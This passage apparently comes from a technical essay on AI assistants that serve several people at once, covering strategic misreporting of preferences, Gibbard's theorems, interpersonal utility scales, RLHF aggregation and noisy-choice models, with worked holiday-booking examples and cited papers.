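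A penalty that falls only on lies would be better still. If a flexible Ann felt guilty enough about a false claim to lose at least 1, she would tell the truth. A rigid Ann would lose nothing, and the group would get the full 3.6. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) studies a sender who can use both messages that carry no penalty and messages that carry one for misreporting. As the penalty shrinks, the model approaches ordinary cheap talk. A designer who hopes guilt will stop people from deceiving an assistant therefore needs to know how strong that guilt will be. In the holiday example, if the assistant trusts a flexible Ann, a guilt penalty of 0.9 isn't enough to keep her honest.

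### Reports to a fixed rule

An assistant that can commit to a rule in advance has more options. Ideally, honesty would always be best under the rule, so nobody would have to guess what anyone else will do. Game theorists call a rule straightforward if every person, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that is best for them no matter what the others do. Booking the average of Ann's and Bob's reported ideals isn't straightforward, because Ann's best report depends on Bob's. If her ideal is 0.7, her best report is 0.9 when he reports 0.5 and 0.6 when he reports 0.8.

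Allan Gibbard proved two theorems about straightforward rules, and Fickinger and colleagues restate them for assistants that learn from demonstrations. The 1973 theorem covers rules that don't use chance. If people may have any preferences over the outcomes, such a rule can be straightforward only if it limits the possible outcomes to two or lets one person decide.

The 1978 theorem covers rules that use chance. It applies to strategies that are "versatile", meaning that each is the best choice for a whole range of utility functions and not only for a few exceptional ones. Under this condition, every straightforward rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds:

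- Duple rules limit the possible outcomes to two.
- Unilateral rules let one person choose from a fixed menu of lotteries over outcomes.

Drawing a name from a hat and letting that person choose the trip is a lottery over unilateral rules. The binding rule in the holiday example is unilateral too. Ann chooses between the lake and a lottery over the mountains and the sea. Bob has no say, but this does little harm because everyone already knows his utilities. If they were private as well, a rule that took no input from him could easily result in a trip he hated.

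The theorems require that people could have any preferences, but in the averaging example everyone has one ideal share and likes other shares less the further they are from it. The assistant can then commit to booking the median of Ann's report, Bob's report and 1/2. If Ann reports honestly and the booking is below her ideal, raising her report changes nothing, and lowering it can only make the booking worse for her. The same argument applies when the booking is above her ideal, and it also applies to Bob, so honesty is always best for both of them. But the rule ignores some useful information, and its expected total loss is 0.104, the same as with two cheap-talk messages.

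The assistant can do better if honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average over the other person's types. Suppose it starts at 1/2 and promises to move the booking by the difference between Ann's reported ideal and 1/2, up to 1/6 in either direction. It then does the same for Bob. Because Bob's adjustments average out to zero, Ann gets what she asks for on average, within the limits, and has no reason to exaggerate. The expected total loss is 0.093, slightly below the 0.095 of the finest cheap-talk equilibrium.

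The assistant must commit to the rule in advance. If Ann reports 0.6 and Bob reports 0.55, the rule sets the booking at 0.65, which is more than either of them wants. An assistant that could depart from the rule after seeing the reports would book 0.575, and people who expected that would go back to exaggerating.

Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorems by treating a demonstration as a vote. With finitely many states, actions and steps, each human has finitely many possible demonstrations, and the assistant's learning method is a fixed rule that turns demonstrations into behaviour. The theorems therefore apply even if nobody thinks of the method as a promise. When the humans care mainly about what the assistant does afterwards, the only straightforward methods are the ones Gibbard described, which Fickinger and colleagues consider unacceptable. They also doubt that restricting preferences,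 as in the median rule, is realistic for demonstrations, because real tasks often have several good solutions with worse ones in between.

The theorems don't imply that people usually gain by lying. In their follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues calculate how often strategy matters in a plurality vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking. For two thirds of the possible utility functions, a voter's best vote doesn't depend on how the others vote.

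In the earlier gridworld test, the second human's best route was honest against one partner and dishonest against another, so the learning method was not straightforward. The test can't show how common incentives to be dishonest are, because it covers only two partners and its solver only approximates her best 40-step route against each.

Fickinger and colleagues treat Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a real case of exaggeration. Tay learned from its users' messages, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extremely racist messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where sending such messages would have had bad consequences for the sender.

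## Why behaviour cannot put the humans' utilities on one scale

Even if Ann and Bob never exaggerate and the assistant can watch any number of their choices, it may still not know which trip has the largest sum of utilities. To add Ann's utility to Bob's, it has to know how large one unit of hers is compared with one unit of his, and none of their choices depend on that.

A utility function summarises a person's choices, including choices between lotteries. Multiplying Ann's utility u by a positive constant a and adding a constant b leaves every comparison of expected utilities unchanged, so a × u + b predicts the same choices as u.

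The two constants affect the sum differently. Adding b raises the sum by b for every trip, so the best trip stays the same. (It can matter for other welfare functions. If the assistant looks only at the worse-off person, adding enough to Ann's utility means that only Bob's wishes count.) Multiplying Ann's utility can change the best trip. In the holiday example, let k be the number by which we multiply all of Ann's utilities, and leave Bob's alone:

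| k | Sums if Ann is rigid (mountains, sea, lake) | Best trip | Sums if Ann is flexible | Best trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 2, 2 | Sea or lake | 1.5, 2, 3 | Lake |
| 1 | 3, 2, 2 | Mountains | 3, 2, 4 | Lake |
| 3 | 9, 2, 2 | Mountains | 9, 2, 8 | Mountains |

If Ann is rigid, the mountains become best once 3k exceeds 2, which happens when k is above 2/3. If she is flexible, they become best once 3k exceeds 2k + 2, which happens when k is above 2. Changing k does not change her preferences in either case. For example, a flexible Ann is indifferent between the lake and a lottery that gives her the mountains with probability 2/3 and the sea otherwise, because 2k = 2/3 × 3k for every k. Her choices show that the lake's utility lies two thirds of the way from the sea's to the mountains', but they do not show how large the difference between the sea and the mountains is.

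The values 2/3 and 2 are also the weights at which the best plan changed earlier, because multiplying Ann's utility by k has the same effect as counting her k times as much as Bob. Deciding to count everyone equally therefore doesn't determine the best plan until the utilities have a common scale.

With one human, the constant can matter while the assistant is unsure of her preferences, but not once it knows them, because whatever maximises u also maximises k × u. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she wants soup and a 0.4 probability that she wants a sandwich. If getting the right meal is worth 1 either way, it should make soup. If a sandwich is worth 2 to someone who wants one, it should make a sandwich. Once she shows which meal she wants, it should make that meal on either scale. With Ann and Bob, the constants still matter after the assistant has learned everything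 it can about both.

### What noisy choices add

Mistakes are evidence of how strong a preference is. If Ann always picks the better of two trips, we learn only how she ranks them. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she makes more mistakes when the trips are closer in value, so her error rate shows the size of the difference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons of this kind narrow down the possible reward functions more than perfectly consistent ones do.

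The result assumes the consistency parameter β is known. But the choice probabilities depend only on the product β × u, so tripling Ann's utilities and dividing her β by three leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose Ann chooses the mountains 70.5 percent of the time, the lake 26 percent and the sea 3.5 percent. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 with β = 1 fit these numbers perfectly, and so do utilities of 9, 6 and 0 with β = 1/3. The assistant should book the lake under the first set and the mountains under the second.

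The usual response is to assume that β is the same for everyone, but this treats inconsistent choices as a sign of mild preferences. Suppose Ann is rigid and the original utilities are correct, but she answers the assistant's questions when she is tired, so her β is 0.5 while Bob's is 1. Offered the mountains or the lake, she picks the mountains 82 percent of the time, and Bob picks the lake 88 percent of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both infers that the mountains are worth only 1.5 to Ann and the lake is worth 2 to Bob. It books the lake or the sea, and the group gets 2 instead of 3. More data of the same kind would make the assistant more confident in these wrong estimates.

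Other researchers interpret the same parameter the opposite way. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares methods of combining several annotators' judgments. In one of them, annotator u prefers item i to item j with probability σ(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the scores s are the same for all annotators, and γᵤ is u's own multiplier. The method treats γᵤ as a measure of reliability. This is reasonable when everyone is trying to judge the same thing, such as the quality of an essay, but Ann and Bob are each reporting their own wishes. Ann's choices look the same whether her multiplier is low because she is careless or because she cares little. If she is careless, the assistant should divide the multiplier out before adding up the utilities, but if she cares little, doing so would exaggerate her preferences.

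Attention raises a related problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a comparison with the equation

log odds = default + attention × difference in reward.

If attention varies, a choice close to 50–50 can mean that two options are about equally good, or that the person didn't notice an important difference between them. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some combination of defaults and attention levels reproduces the observed choices exactly. If a person has no defaults and pays equal attention to every comparison, attention only rescales their rewards. Xing calls this case harmless, which is true for learning one person's ranking. But if Ann pays twice as much attention as Bob, her rewards appear twice as large relative to his, which changes the sum of their rewards.

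### What unlimited data can and cannot settle

Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, a kind of data is good enough for a task if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result. They find that choices between lotteries do not determine a reward function's scale. These choices are still enough to find an optimal policy for one human in a known environment, because R and k × R have the same optimal policies for any positive k. They are not enough to maximise the sum of several humans' rewards, because each human's k can vary separately.

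Potential shaping, another ambiguity in their results, causes no trouble when we add the humans' rewards. It means choosing a number Φ(s) for every state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions cancel along any path except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the values of all policies shift by the same amount. If Ann's and Bob's rewards both contain unknown shaping terms, the shaping terms in the summed reward also cancel along any path, except for a term that depends on the starting state.

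Some methods remove the shaping ambiguity too. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. They prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reveal the reward up to an added constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the single-environment analysis to more general states and actions, and the shaping terms remain unknown in that setting.

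Watching people in more environments can't put their rewards on a common scale unless we already know how large their bonus for variety is. Multiplying a person's reward and bonus by the same number leaves their behaviour unchanged in every environment.

### Learning from many users at once

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on feedback from many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), users compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a single reward model to their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Several recent papers examine whether this process maximises the users' average utility.

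Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by "distortion", the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

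in the worst case. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best average utility. The loss arises because the data mix together the choices of many different people. Gölz and colleagues note that with many repeated comparisons from each person, we could recover each person's utilities up to an added constant and choose the best option. But this works only because they have assumed a common β. Without that assumption, repeated comparisons would reveal each person's β × u, and the scales would still be unknown.

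*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even unlimited anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward. It also shows that the outcome of a standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), depends on how consistently people choose. In its example, half of the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. DPO ranks the first answer above the second when users choose fairly consistently, but reverses that order when β, which measures this consistency, is halved for every user.

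Shirali and colleagues then ask which ways of combining rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. In their model, choices determine each person's reward up to an added constant, and under weak conditions only weighted sums pass the test. Ranking by the worst-off person's reward fails, for instance, because the added constants determine who is worst off. If we apply the same test when everyone's β is also unknown, weighted sums fail too, unless all the weight is on one person.

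*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) finds that standard RLHF gives less weight to people who are confident in their choices. Suppose 70 percent of users slightly prefer a new answer to the old one, by 1 unit, and 30 percent strongly prefer the old one, by 10 units. The new answer wins 51 percent of the comparisons, so RLHF favours it, even though it lowers average utility by 2.3 units (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3).

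Aouad and colleagues propose an estimator that uses only the majority winner in each pair of answers. They prove that it ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, which isn't the case in this example. In tests with simulated users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent.

The conclusion that RLHF chose wrongly here assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. The data would be exactly the same if the minority preferred the old answer by only 1 unit but chose ten times as consistently. The new answer's average utility would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and RLHF would have chosen correctly.

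### When people never make mistakes

At the other extreme, people may choose with perfect consistency. Fickinger and colleagues study this case in a setting with a fixed set of options, called arms. In each round, an assistant either picks an arm or lets one of several humans pick. The assistant sees which arms the humans pick but not how much they enjoy them. The researchers measure the assistant's performance by regret, the total welfare lost compared with always picking the best arm.

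An "explore-then-commit" assistant lets the humans choose for a while and then settles on one arm. Its regret is zero with one perfectly consistent human, because her first choice is the best arm. But with several humans, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T for some utilities.

Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. On that scale, a flexible Ann values the mountains, sea and lake at 0.6, 0 and 0.4, a rigid Ann at 1, 0 and 0, and Bob at 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Both types of Ann pick the mountains every time, so watching her for longer beforehand wouldn't help the assistant tell which type she is. If it commits to the mountains and she is flexible, the group's total utility is 0.6 per round instead of the 0.9 it would get from the lake, a loss of 300 over 1,000 rounds. If it commits to the lake and she is rigid, the total is 0.5 per round instead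 of 1, a loss of 500 over the same period.

This loss arises because the assistant never learns what Ann thinks of her second choice. It is separate from the problem of scale, which Fickinger and colleagues remove by assuming that everyone's utilities add up to the same total. Under that assumption, the assistant could learn everything it needs by offering Ann lotteries. Fickinger and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, in which a person's choice is carried out only if they haven't picked that arm before. This gives people a reason to reveal their full ranking, and with M arms the distortion then grows no faster than √(M log M). That bound also relies on equal totals, because if Ann's utilities could add up to any amount, a ranking would put no limit on how much the group might lose.

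### Ways of choosing a scale

Since choices don't supply a scale, a designer has to get one from elsewhere. One approach is to normalise everyone's utilities in the same way:

- Equal range sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1.
- Equal sum sets the worst option at 0 and makes the utilities add up to 1.
- Equal variance gives everyone's utilities the same spread around their average.

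Each rule implies a value of k, the factor by which it rescales Ann's original utilities relative to Bob's:

| Rule | k if Ann is flexible | Best trip | k if Ann is rigid | Best trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.67 | Lake | 0.67 | Three-way tie |
| Equal sum | 0.80 | Lake | 1.33 | Mountains |
| Equal variance | 0.76 | Lake | 0.67 | Three-way tie |

Scaling everyone's utilities to an equal range gives someone who barely cares where they go as much influence as someone who dreads one of the trips. It also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the assistant adds a trip to the desert, worth 0 to a rigid Ann and −2 to Bob. Bob's range doubles from 2 to 4, so each unit of his original utility counts half as much. k rises to 1.33, and the mountains now win outright. If the utilities are scaled to equal variance instead, adding the desert raises k from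 0.67 to 1.28, and the mountains again win outright.

Equal sum favours people who like only one thing. The mountains are worth 3 to both types of Ann on the original scale, but the rule gives the rigid type more influence because she doesn't enjoy the lake. The result also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the north and south shores of the lake count as two trips, k for a rigid Ann rises from 1.33 to 2, although nothing about the holiday has changed.

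These choices matter in practice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way to combine stakeholders' views on how to prioritise patients. Each stakeholder has a list of weights for the relevant criteria. The method rescales each list so that its squared weights add up to 1, then averages the lists. The paper also gives the option of making the weights themselves add up to 1 instead.

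Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares equally about both. If each stakeholder's weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the combined weights are 1.71 and 0.71. If they are scaled so that the weights themselves sum to 1, the combined weights are 1.5 and 0.5. When patient A is ahead by 1 point on the first criterion and patient B is ahead by 2.7 points on the second, B ranks higher under the squared scaling and A ranks higher under the plain one.

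If a designer measured Ann's and Bob's utilities by how much each would pay for their preferred trip, the sum would favour whoever has more money, because a rich person will usually pay more for the same enjoyment. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) see little justification for comparing people's utilities in this way. In one of their examples, adding up monetary measures of utility reverses the ranking of two tax reforms that raise the same revenue.

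People could also state how strongly they feel. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses people's ratings of four coffees to measure welfare. Its method gives different answers to different groups of users and achieves an average worst-group distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treats everyone alike. These figures are meaningful only if a given difference in ratings represents the same difference in enjoyment for everyone. If people instead give their favourite coffee the top rating and their least favourite the bottom one, using the ratings amounts to assuming that everyone's utilities span the same range.

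Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let people divide a total probability of 1 among the possible answers. This gives more detail than a single choice, but someone who puts nearly everything on one answer may feel strongly or may simply be very sure which answer they prefer. Stated feelings can also mislead because, as the economist Amartya Sen emphasised, people who have adapted to hardship may report being content with little.

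Another option is to put a prior over k. Choices can't correct this prior, since they reveal only the product of scale and consistency. The result can also depend on whose utility we use as the unit. Suppose Ann is rigid, and one of her units is equally likely to be worth 1/3 or 4/3 of Bob's. Measured in Bob's units, the mountains are worth 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 on average and the sea is worth 2, so the mountains win. Measured in Ann's units, with the same probabilities, one of Bob's units is worth either 3 or 0.75, which averages 1.875. The sea is then worth 3.75 on average and the mountains 3, so the sea wins.

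Some rules don't need a common scale. Nash's bargaining rule, which Park and colleagues also discuss, maximises the product of people's gains over a baseline, such as each person's worst option. Multiplying Ann's utility by k multiplies every product by k, so the best option stays the same. If Ann is flexible, the rule picks the lake, where the product is 2 × 2 = 4. If she is rigid, every trip gives one of them no gain, so every trip's product is zero and the rule picks a coin toss between the mountains and one of Bob's trips. But the result now depends on the baseline as much as it did on the scale, and someone has to choose that baseline.

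*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two other rules that need no common scale. One takes a vote on each decision, and the other follows a randomly chosen person. Neither gives people a reason to exaggerate, but both ignore how strongly people feel. If Ann is flexible and Bob, when chosen, tosses a coin between the sea and the lake, following a random person gives an average sum of 3. Always booking the lake would give 4 on the original scale.

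### A fact or a value judgment

All of these methods rely on an assumption in addition to people's choices. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such an assumption is a factual claim or a moral view.

Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of different people's satisfaction have no scientific basis. He described a high-caste Indian who rejected utilitarianism because he believed himself ten times as capable of happiness as an "untouchable". Robbins found the claim repugnant but knew of no observation that could refute it. In our terms, the man was asserting k = 10, and his choices would have been the same with k = 1. Robbins thought we should usually treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but for ethical rather than scientific reasons.

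John Harsanyi considered the question factual, at least in principle. When we decide which of two friends would enjoy a spare concert ticket more, we compare their satisfaction by imagining ourselves in each friend's position, with that friend's tastes. Harsanyi argued that if two people behave and react alike in all relevant respects, we have no good reason to suppose that one secretly feels ten times as much. This is a serious answer to the man in Robbins's story. It gives less guidance about Ann and Bob, because they react differently. Two careful observers could imagine themselves in Ann's and Bob's positions and still disagree about k. Harsanyi's better-known theorem, that a group's preferences should be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, doesn't determine the weights.

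Caradonna and Raines try to base comparisons on preferences alone. They call utilities comparable when we can measure them in a common unit. If everyone's utility rises by exactly t when they receive t more units of some good, that good provides the unit, as a standard metre does for length. But several units may fit the same preferences. They show that, for choices between lotteries, the ordinary sum of utilities, the equal-range sum and Nash's rule all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. Choosing among the units may again take a value judgment, and Caradonna and Raines do not claim that any of them measures what people actually feel.

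Sen's position is easier to apply. He pointed out in 1970 that we can compare people's utilities roughly even when we can't compare them exactly. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, because this holds on any remotely plausible scale.

The same approach works in the holiday example. The coordinator's plan has the highest sum whenever k lies between 2/3 and 2, so if the assistant's designer is confident of that range, a more precise value wouldn't change any booking. If k could be anywhere between 0.5 and 3, the assistant can still rule out the sea for a flexible Ann, because the lake is better on every scale. But it can't tell whether to book her the lake or the mountains.

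## Treating the humans as noisy actors without strategies

The assistant still faces a POMDP when the humans disagree, as long as each of them follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the assistant's policy. People may make mistakes under such a rule, but they never change their behaviour to influence the assistant. Most of the previous section's methods for learning from many users rely on this assumption.

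### The POMDP

Let πᵢ(aᵢ | s, θᵢ) be the probability that human i takes action aᵢ in state s if her type is θᵢ. The assistant's problem is then as follows:

- The hidden state is (s, θ₁, …, θ_N), of which the assistant sees s.
- The assistant chooses an action aᴿ.
- Each human i acts according to πᵢ, and the assistant observes everyone's actions.
- The next state depends on all the actions through T, and the types stay the same.
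- The reward is w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N, where wᵢ is the weight on human i.
- The starting belief is the common prior P₀.

In this POMDP, the assistant chooses only its own action. With three humans, five types each and three actions per player, it has three options at every step. The coordinator had 43 million, because it also had to choose a table of instructions for each human. *AssistanceZero* credits the one-human version to Shah and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that finding the best reply to a fixed human policy is a POMDP. The argument also applies to humans with different payoffs, because their payoffs no longer affect how they act.

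The designer has to supply both the rules πᵢ and the weights wᵢ. Choices alone can't determine the weights because, as discussed in the previous section, they don't distinguish the scale of a person's utility from her consistency β.

A much simpler method can work with one noisy human. Fickinger and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Chan and colleagues about a human who repeatedly suggests one of several options. If she suggests her best option more often than any other, an assistant that always picks the most frequent suggestion so far has a finite total expected loss, no matter how long it plays.

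Counting suggestions can fail when there are two humans. Suppose Ann is flexible, and she and Bob are both Boltzmann-rational with β = 1:

| | Mountains | Sea | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often Ann suggests it | 70.5% | 3.5% | 26.0% |
| How often Bob suggests it | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Average | **38.4%** | 25.2% | 36.4% |
| Sum of their utilities | 3 | 2 | **4** |

The mountains get the most suggestions, but the lake has the highest sum of Ann's and Bob's values. An assistant that knows β can infer this from their choices. The ratio of 70.5 to 26.0 in Ann's choices shows that she values the mountains 1 unit more than the lake, and Bob's choices show that he values the lake 2 units more than the mountains.

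### A separate belief about each person

If the prior treats the humans' types as independent, the assistant can keep a separate belief bᵢ about each person. After human i takes action aᵢ, the new belief is

bᵢ(θᵢ) × πᵢ(aᵢ | s, θᵢ),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. What Bob does has no effect on the belief about Ann. With five humans and ten types each, the assistant stores 5 × 10 = 50 numbers instead of one for each of the 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations of types. The expected reward splits in the same way, because each Rᵢ depends on only one person's type.

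Splitting the assistant's belief into a separate one for each person requires each person's action to depend only on her own type and on public information. The split fails if Bob knows whether Ann is flexible and acts on that knowledge. It also fails if the assistant can't tell who did what. Suppose Ann and Bob are each equally likely to want the mountains or the sea, and the assistant learns only that each trip got one vote. It now knows that they want different things, but two separate beliefs, each giving both trips a probability of 1/2, can't represent that.

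The assistant can't plan for each person separately, because every booking affects everybody. Planning can be hard even with one human, as *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) shows for its hidden-goal MDPs. In this model, the human's policy depends only on the state and her goal, and "need not be optimal in any sense". Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action is deterministic.

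In Fern and colleagues' proof, the human's goal is one clause of a logical formula. She and the assistant take turns setting the variables to true or false, and she chooses by coin toss. The assistant scores 1 if her clause comes out true. It learns nothing about which clause is hers until the end, so it can be sure of scoring only if it has a way to make the whole formula true. Fern and colleagues consider such cases pathological, since real people's actions usually reveal something about their goals. For a restricted class of problems, in which the human accepts help only when it is useful and unhelpful offers do no harm, they prove that an assistant looking one step ahead loses little compared with one that knows the goal.

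Noise also increases the number of beliefs the assistant might hold. With the coordinator's tables, a known prior over five types could lead to only 31 beliefs. A noisy action shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out, so new beliefs can appear for as long as play continues.

### Noise that responds to the assistant

A noisy human can still be strategic. Malik and colleagues illustrate this with their cooking game. A human who chooses ingredients by looking only at her recipe and what is already prepared is part of the assistant's environment. This stops being true if she considers how the assistant will respond, even if she makes mistakes. Both humans can be Boltzmann-rational, but the value in the exponential is that of the action by itself for the first human, and that of everything that follows from the action under the assistant's plan for the second.

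With one human and a shared payoff, the modified update handles a responsive human, because the assistant's plan determines the value of each of her actions. With several humans, the value of Ann's action also depends on what Bob is likely to do, and the value of his depends on her. We then have to find probabilities for both that fit together. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey called such a solution a quantal response equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it for games with many steps by the condition

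πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(λQᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(λQᵢ(s, a′ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over human i's possible actions a′ᵢ, λ plays the role of β, and Qᵢ is her expected return given everyone else's policies. If there is only one agent, the condition reduces to a single-agent planning equation, which Garrido-Merchán identifies as the "soft" Bellman equation of reinforcement learning.

Consider the earlier example in which Ann and Bob must both approve a trip, with payoffs of 3 and 1 for the mountains and 1 and 2 for the sea. Let p and q be the probabilities that Ann and Bob approve the mountains. Approving the mountains rather than the sea is worth 4q − 1 more to Ann and 3p − 2 more to Bob, so

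p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3p − 2))).

With β = 1, the only solution is p = 0.80 and q = 0.60. With β = 3, there are at least three solutions, including one where both people nearly always approve the mountains and another where both nearly always approve the sea. Enough noise can therefore remove the problem of choosing between equilibria, but it returns as people become more consistent. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) proves uniqueness for a related equilibrium concept in one-step games. It also shows the concept is tractable in discounted games with many steps, under assumptions about how the players' incentives interact.

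An observer can still learn about the rewards of people who play this way. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies two players with exactly opposed interests and uses their quantal response equilibrium to infer which rewards could have produced it. An assistant's task is harder because its own policy is part of the game it is trying to interpret.

In the original holiday example, noise of this kind doesn't make Ann's messages useful. Suppose that saying "rigid" instead of "flexible" raises the probability of the mountains by m, at the lake's expense. This is worth m to a flexible Ann and 3m to a rigid one. Let t = exp(−βm). A flexible Ann says "rigid" with probability 1 / (1 + t) and a rigid Ann with probability 1 / (1 + t³), so the message is

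(1 + t) / (1 + t³) = 1 / (1 − t + t²)

times as likely to come from a rigid Ann. This ratio is never above 4/3, its value at t = 1/2. But the prior favours "flexible" by 0.6 to 0.4, so the assistant needs a ratio of at least 3/2 before it will book the mountains. It therefore always books the lake, for a sum of 3.2, however noisy or consistent Ann is.

### The cost of a wrong model

Now suppose the designer assumes that Ann reports her type honestly but makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. After hearing "rigid", the assistant believes she is flexible with probability

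0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1/7,

and it books the mountains. After "flexible", the probability is 0.93 and it books the lake. If the model is right, the expected sum is 0.6 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3) + 0.4 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2) = 3.5.

But Ann again does best by always saying "rigid":

| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann errs 10 percent of the time, as assumed | 2.34 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
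| Ann always says "rigid" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The assistant ignores Ann and books the lake | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 |

Listening to her is now worse than ignoring her, and Bob bears the whole loss.

Raising the assumed error rate changes the assistant's bookings only when the rate crosses 40 percent. Below that, the assistant still books the mountains after "rigid", and above it, the assistant always books the lake. Asking Ann again makes the problem worse if the model treats her mistakes as independent, because after three reports of "rigid" the assistant assigns a probability of only 0.2 percent to her being flexible.

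As in the earlier comparison with a fully honest Ann, listening can still be better if strategic people are rare. Here it beats ignoring everyone when fewer than 60 percent of the Anns always say "rigid".

A designer with many users can also check the model. If it is correct, 42 percent of reports should be "rigid", and the probability that ten different Anns all report "rigid" is about 1 in 5,900. The same check is much less useful with repeated reports from one person, because a rigid Ann would say "rigid" almost every time.

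### When honesty is the best strategy

The noisy model is safer when honesty is in people's interest. In their follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues show that honesty is in people's interest when their demonstrations matter enough to them. Each human's utility again combines the value she places on her own demonstration and on the assistant's behaviour, but the demonstration now has weight κ and the assistant's behaviour has weight 1.

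If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, everyone does best by demonstrating honestly when κ is above M, whatever learning method the assistant uses. A person loses at least κ by demonstrating dishonestly, and can gain at most M from the change in the assistant's behaviour. If rewards aren't all whole numbers, the bound is M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best, not the discount factor. A flexible Ann values the mountains at 3 and the lake at 2, so M = 3 and γ = 1, and any κ above 3 is enough for her.

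These bounds fit one-step tasks. Over T steps, the assistant's behaviour can be worth up to T × M to her, while a dishonest demonstration may still lose her only one unit, so the weight may have to exceed T × M. In the gridworld test, the strategic human became honest only when κ was above about 100, and social welfare then rose significantly.

More demonstrations have the same effect as a higher κ. In their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues consider an assistant that watches each human choose T times and then acts once. It counts each human's most frequent choice as her vote, so she has to choose dishonestly about half the time to change it. With rewards of at most 3 and a gap of 1, seven demonstrations are enough to ensure that doing so loses her more reward than it gains. But each human pursues her own favourite while demonstrating, so more demonstrations make the group wait longer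 for a good compromise.

Weaker incentives to lie still help. In the plurality vote described earlier, where each voter's utilities for the three options add up to 1, strategy matters for 1/3 of the possible utility functions. Suppose the other two votes go to a voter's second and third choices. If she votes honestly, there is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, so she gains by lying when her utility u₂ for it is above 1/3.

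If her own choice also counts toward her utility, with κ = 1, honesty is worth u₁ + 1/3 and lying is worth 2u₂. With utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, honesty is better, at 0.83 against 0.8 for lying. With 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02, lying is still better. The proportion of utility functions for which lying can be better falls to 1/9, and for any κ it is 1/(3 + 6κ).

The follow-up paper gives the last figure, 1/9, as the proportion of utility functions that remain open to manipulation, whereas the first paper gives it as the proportion that demonstrations protect. The calculation supports the follow-up paper, since demonstrations protect 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 of the utility functions and leave 1/9 exposed.

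Even honest demonstrations can mislead the assistant, because both of Ann's types choose the mountains when traveling alone. If the assistant assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it expects a flexible Ann to go to the lake 26 percent of the time. After two mountain holidays in a row, it assigns probability 0.47 to her being flexible and books the mountains. She can mislead it by being more consistent than it expects, and she is not deterred from doing so whatever the value of κ.

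Ties also leave room for strategy. Bob enjoys the sea and the lake equally, so he can choose between them with the other votes in mind without giving up any enjoyment. A high κ guarantees only that he won't demonstrate the mountains.

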